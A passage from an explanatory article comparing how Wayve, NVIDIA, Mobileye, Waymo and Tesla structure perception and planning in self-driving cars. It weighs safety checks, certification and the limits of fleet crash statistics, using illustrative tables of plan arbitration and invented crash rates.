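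Wayve's engineers object to pre-programmed safety logic because nobody can write rules for every unusual situation. Vijay Badrinarayanan, its vice-president of AI, told Reuters that such logic "becomes brittle", whereas human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious when they don't know what will happen next. SafetyNet's missing rule about the edge of the lane supports the claim that rules leave gaps. But to become more cautious as a human would, the car must recognise that it is in an unusual situation, and the monitors tested on VAD were not reliable at that. Wayve's argument is also stronger against scripting the car's whole response than against setting a few firm limits on what the car may do.

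Nissan plans to use Wayve's system in Japan. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the "most advanced" but said it was difficult to see how it makes decisions. Claims Journal also reports Wayve's claim that it has successfully tested the system in hundreds of cities without first mapping them. This kind of change should make a learned latent space less reliable, so the claim would be important evidence if it included the distances driven and the number of times a safety driver took over. Nikkei Business reports that Turing, a Japanese company that also uses a single model to turn camera images into driving controls, showed videos of driving on snow and in places for which it had done no extra training, but videos of successful drives don't show how often a system fails.

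### NVIDIA's two stacks

NVIDIA supplies carmakers with driving software that runs two systems side by side. The company describes one as a safety-certified stack for perception and planning, and the other as an end-to-end stack that runs a model called Alpamayo. NVIDIA says that in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, the end-to-end stack does the core driving while the conventional stack provides redundancy and guardrails. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief shows the car's controls receiving either a verified end-to-end plan or a fallback plan.

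At the September event, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun described a slightly different arrangement. Each stack produces a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates the two and selects one, in Nikkei Business's account. The difference could matter when the two stacks disagree about the cyclist. Suppose that the arbitration layer uses the conventional stack's agent map and that the conventional planner brakes for any cyclist on it:

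| Cyclist on the conventional map | End-to-end plan | Use the end-to-end plan if it passes the check | Score both plans and use the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Brake | Brakes | Brakes |
| Yes | Hold speed | Brakes, using the fallback | Brakes |
| No | Brake | Brakes | May hold speed |
| No | Hold speed | Hits the cyclist | Hits the cyclist |

In the third row, the conventional map shows an empty road, so both plans pass the safety check and holding speed makes more progress. A layer that scored both plans could therefore discard the correct one. NVIDIA may well have a rule that prevents this, such as preferring the more cautious plan, but such a rule would also make the car brake more often for objects that don't exist.

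Running two stacks does help in the second row, where the conventional stack catches a mistake by the end-to-end model. This can work even if the model missed the cyclist, as long as the conventional stack's perception detected the cyclist.

Alpamayo itself plans from a learned latent. In Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA released in August 2026, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters processes video from up to seven cameras, the car's past motion, and any text instructions. A smaller network then uses the model's internal representation to produce the path. The version for cars has about two billion parameters.

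The large model can also explain its plan in text, draw boxes around the objects it mentions, and name high-level decisions such as yielding or stopping. NVIDIA suggests that a conventional planner could take these decisions as input, which would make them a readable interface within a learned system. In a test on 94,000 recorded clips, the model's decisions overlapped with the correct labels by 62% for speed and 74–75% for steering and lanes. A planner that relied on these decisions would often receive a wrong one, particularly about speed.

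NVIDIA has published driving scores for Alpamayo, but they don't show a clear benefit from the larger model. In closed-loop simulation, the larger model scored 1.50 ± 0.13 and the earlier Alpamayo 1.5 Nano scored 1.37 ± 0.10, so the ranges overlap. Average path error on difficult recorded scenes was 0.911 m for the larger model and 0.916 m for Nano. These tests cover the model alone, so they don't measure how much the conventional stack adds.

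According to NVIDIA's brief, the testing company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's development process and an operating system for cars to the strictest level of a standard on electronic faults. The certification is useful evidence that the computer will run the software as intended, but it doesn't show that the software will detect a cyclist. NVIDIA also describes its guardrails as "deterministic, rule-based functions" and includes perception among them. A deterministic detector always gives the same output for the same input, so it can miss the same cyclist every time.

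### Mobileye's named interface

Mobileye keeps an engineered representation between perception and planning. Its safety methodology describes a perception system that outputs the position and speed of each road user, and a separate driving policy that decides what to do. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) adds RSS and a crowdsourced road map as further "abstractions". GM has also adopted the name, and its *Compound AI* (2026) presents the approach as a structured middle path between modular pipelines and pure end-to-end learning.

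Mobileye argues that the agent map helps with distribution shift. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* reports that the company believes adding abstractions can turn an unfamiliar case into a typical one. For example, Mobileye's recordings include a rare scene of an aeroplane standing on a road, which looks unlike anything in ordinary traffic. If the perception system represents the aeroplane as a stationary object 30 m long, the planner can treat it much like a parked lorry.

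The drawback is that the planner loses whatever the abstraction leaves out. Slides from Mobileye present this as a trade-off between two kinds of error. A system with strong abstractions may be unable to represent reality in full detail, as with PlanT 2.0 and the fence, while a system without them may fit its training data too closely and fail on new examples. The slides don't measure which balance works best.

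Because the planner uses named objects, Mobileye can train it without realistic images. *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (Mobileye, 2026) describes self-play on the company's stored road maps, with simulated cars, buses and pedestrians that can behave in millions of ways. Mobileye claims to generate billions of hours of simulated driving overnight. At GigaFlow's speed, two billion hours in a ten-hour night would take about 540 eight-GPU machines, so the claim is plausible for a large company. However, the amount of practice doesn't measure how well the planner drives in real traffic, and self-play planners can come to rely on cooperation from copies of themselves.

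Mobileye adds a vision-language model to restore some of the missing meaning. This model runs more slowly than the rest of the system and gives the planner structured guidance about the scene instead of a path. Safety-critical control stays with the faster system and its formal rules, so a mistake by the language model should not make the car violate a safe distance. Mobileye (2026) says RSS helps keep the car's decisions within verifiable limits.

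This depends on detecting road users. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two systems that each build a full model of the surroundings, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar. The company also has a tool, Meteor, for finding repeated perception failures. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a detector that might fail to recognise people when their head or legs are hidden. Meteor would describe the suspected failure in words, search for similar images, test whether the error recurs, and add examples to the training data. That could help with detecting a half-hidden cyclist, and Mobileye could use the same method on an end-to-end planner.

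TÜV SÜD certified Mobileye's safety approach for driverless operation in May 2026, according to Mobileye's *AV Safety*. As with NVIDIA, the certification covers the approach and doesn't measure how a car drives.

### The five designs compared

| Company | Planner input | Readable outputs | Independent check | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Learned embeddings from cameras, lidar and radar | Objects, semantic attributes, road graph | Separate validation layer, which probably shares some perception | Company's own crash statistics |
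| Wayve | Learned latent from various sensors | Safety map | Unclear whether the safety map is independent | Company's claim of tests in hundreds of cities |
| NVIDIA | Learned latent in one stack, conventional perception in the other | Boxes, named decisions, written reasons | Conventional stack with its own perception and planner | Company's benchmark scores; outside certification of process and operating system |
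| Tesla | Learned latent from cameras, navigation map and car's motion | Occupancy, road boundaries, objects, signs, lights | Unclear | Company talks |
| Mobileye | Named road users and stored map, with semantic guidance | The planner's own input | RSS, with two perception channels | Company's descriptions; outside certification of safety approach |

Only in Mobileye's design are the readable outputs also the planner's main input.

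### What fleet safety records can show

Waymo reports that in well over 100 million miles without a driver, its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Such a figure can show that a whole system is safe where it operates, but not how much the choice of representation contributed, because the companies' cars differ in many other ways.

One difference between Waymo and Tesla cars is their sensors. Waymo credits radar with detecting objects through heavy rain and fog, and describes its detailed maps as especially helpful in poor visibility. If a Waymo car does better in fog than a Tesla, which has neither, the reason may be the radar and map rather than the planner's use of embeddings or named objects.

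The operating area can even reverse a comparison. Suppose one fleet uses a learned latent and drives equally often on easy and difficult roads, while another uses an agent map and drives mostly on easy ones. These are invented crash rates per million miles:

| Fleet | Easy roads | Difficult roads | Share of miles on difficult roads | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned latent | 1.0 | 4.0 | 50% | 2.5 |
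| Agent map | 1.2 | 5.0 | 10% | 1.6 |

The second fleet has the lower overall crash rate even though it does worse on both kinds of road. Researchers can correct for this if the companies publish their crash counts and mileage for each kind of road, but someone still has to decide which roads are equally difficult.

Supervision also keeps some software mistakes out of the crash record. In a car with a driver-assistance system, such as the Mercedes CLA, a person watches the road and can brake. If the software makes ten dangerous mistakes per million miles and the driver corrects nine, the record shows one crash. A driverless car whose software makes two such mistakes over the same distance may crash twice, and so look worse. A validation layer likewise keeps some of the planner's mistakes out of the record. The record would be more informative if it included how often drivers took over and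 how often the layer rejected a path.

Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters he would not call either end-to-end or more traditional systems safer, according to Claims Journal. Fleet records provide no good evidence that either type is safer.

A company could learn more by installing a planner for each representation in identical cars and assigning the cars at random to the same roads. To reliably detect a 20% difference in crash rates, it would need about 350 crashes in the group with the higher rate. If that group had one serious crash every 50 million miles, each group would have to drive about 17.5 billion miles. Minor crashes and hard braking are much more common, so comparing those would require less driving, but a planner that brakes hard less often doesn't necessarily have fewer serious crashes.
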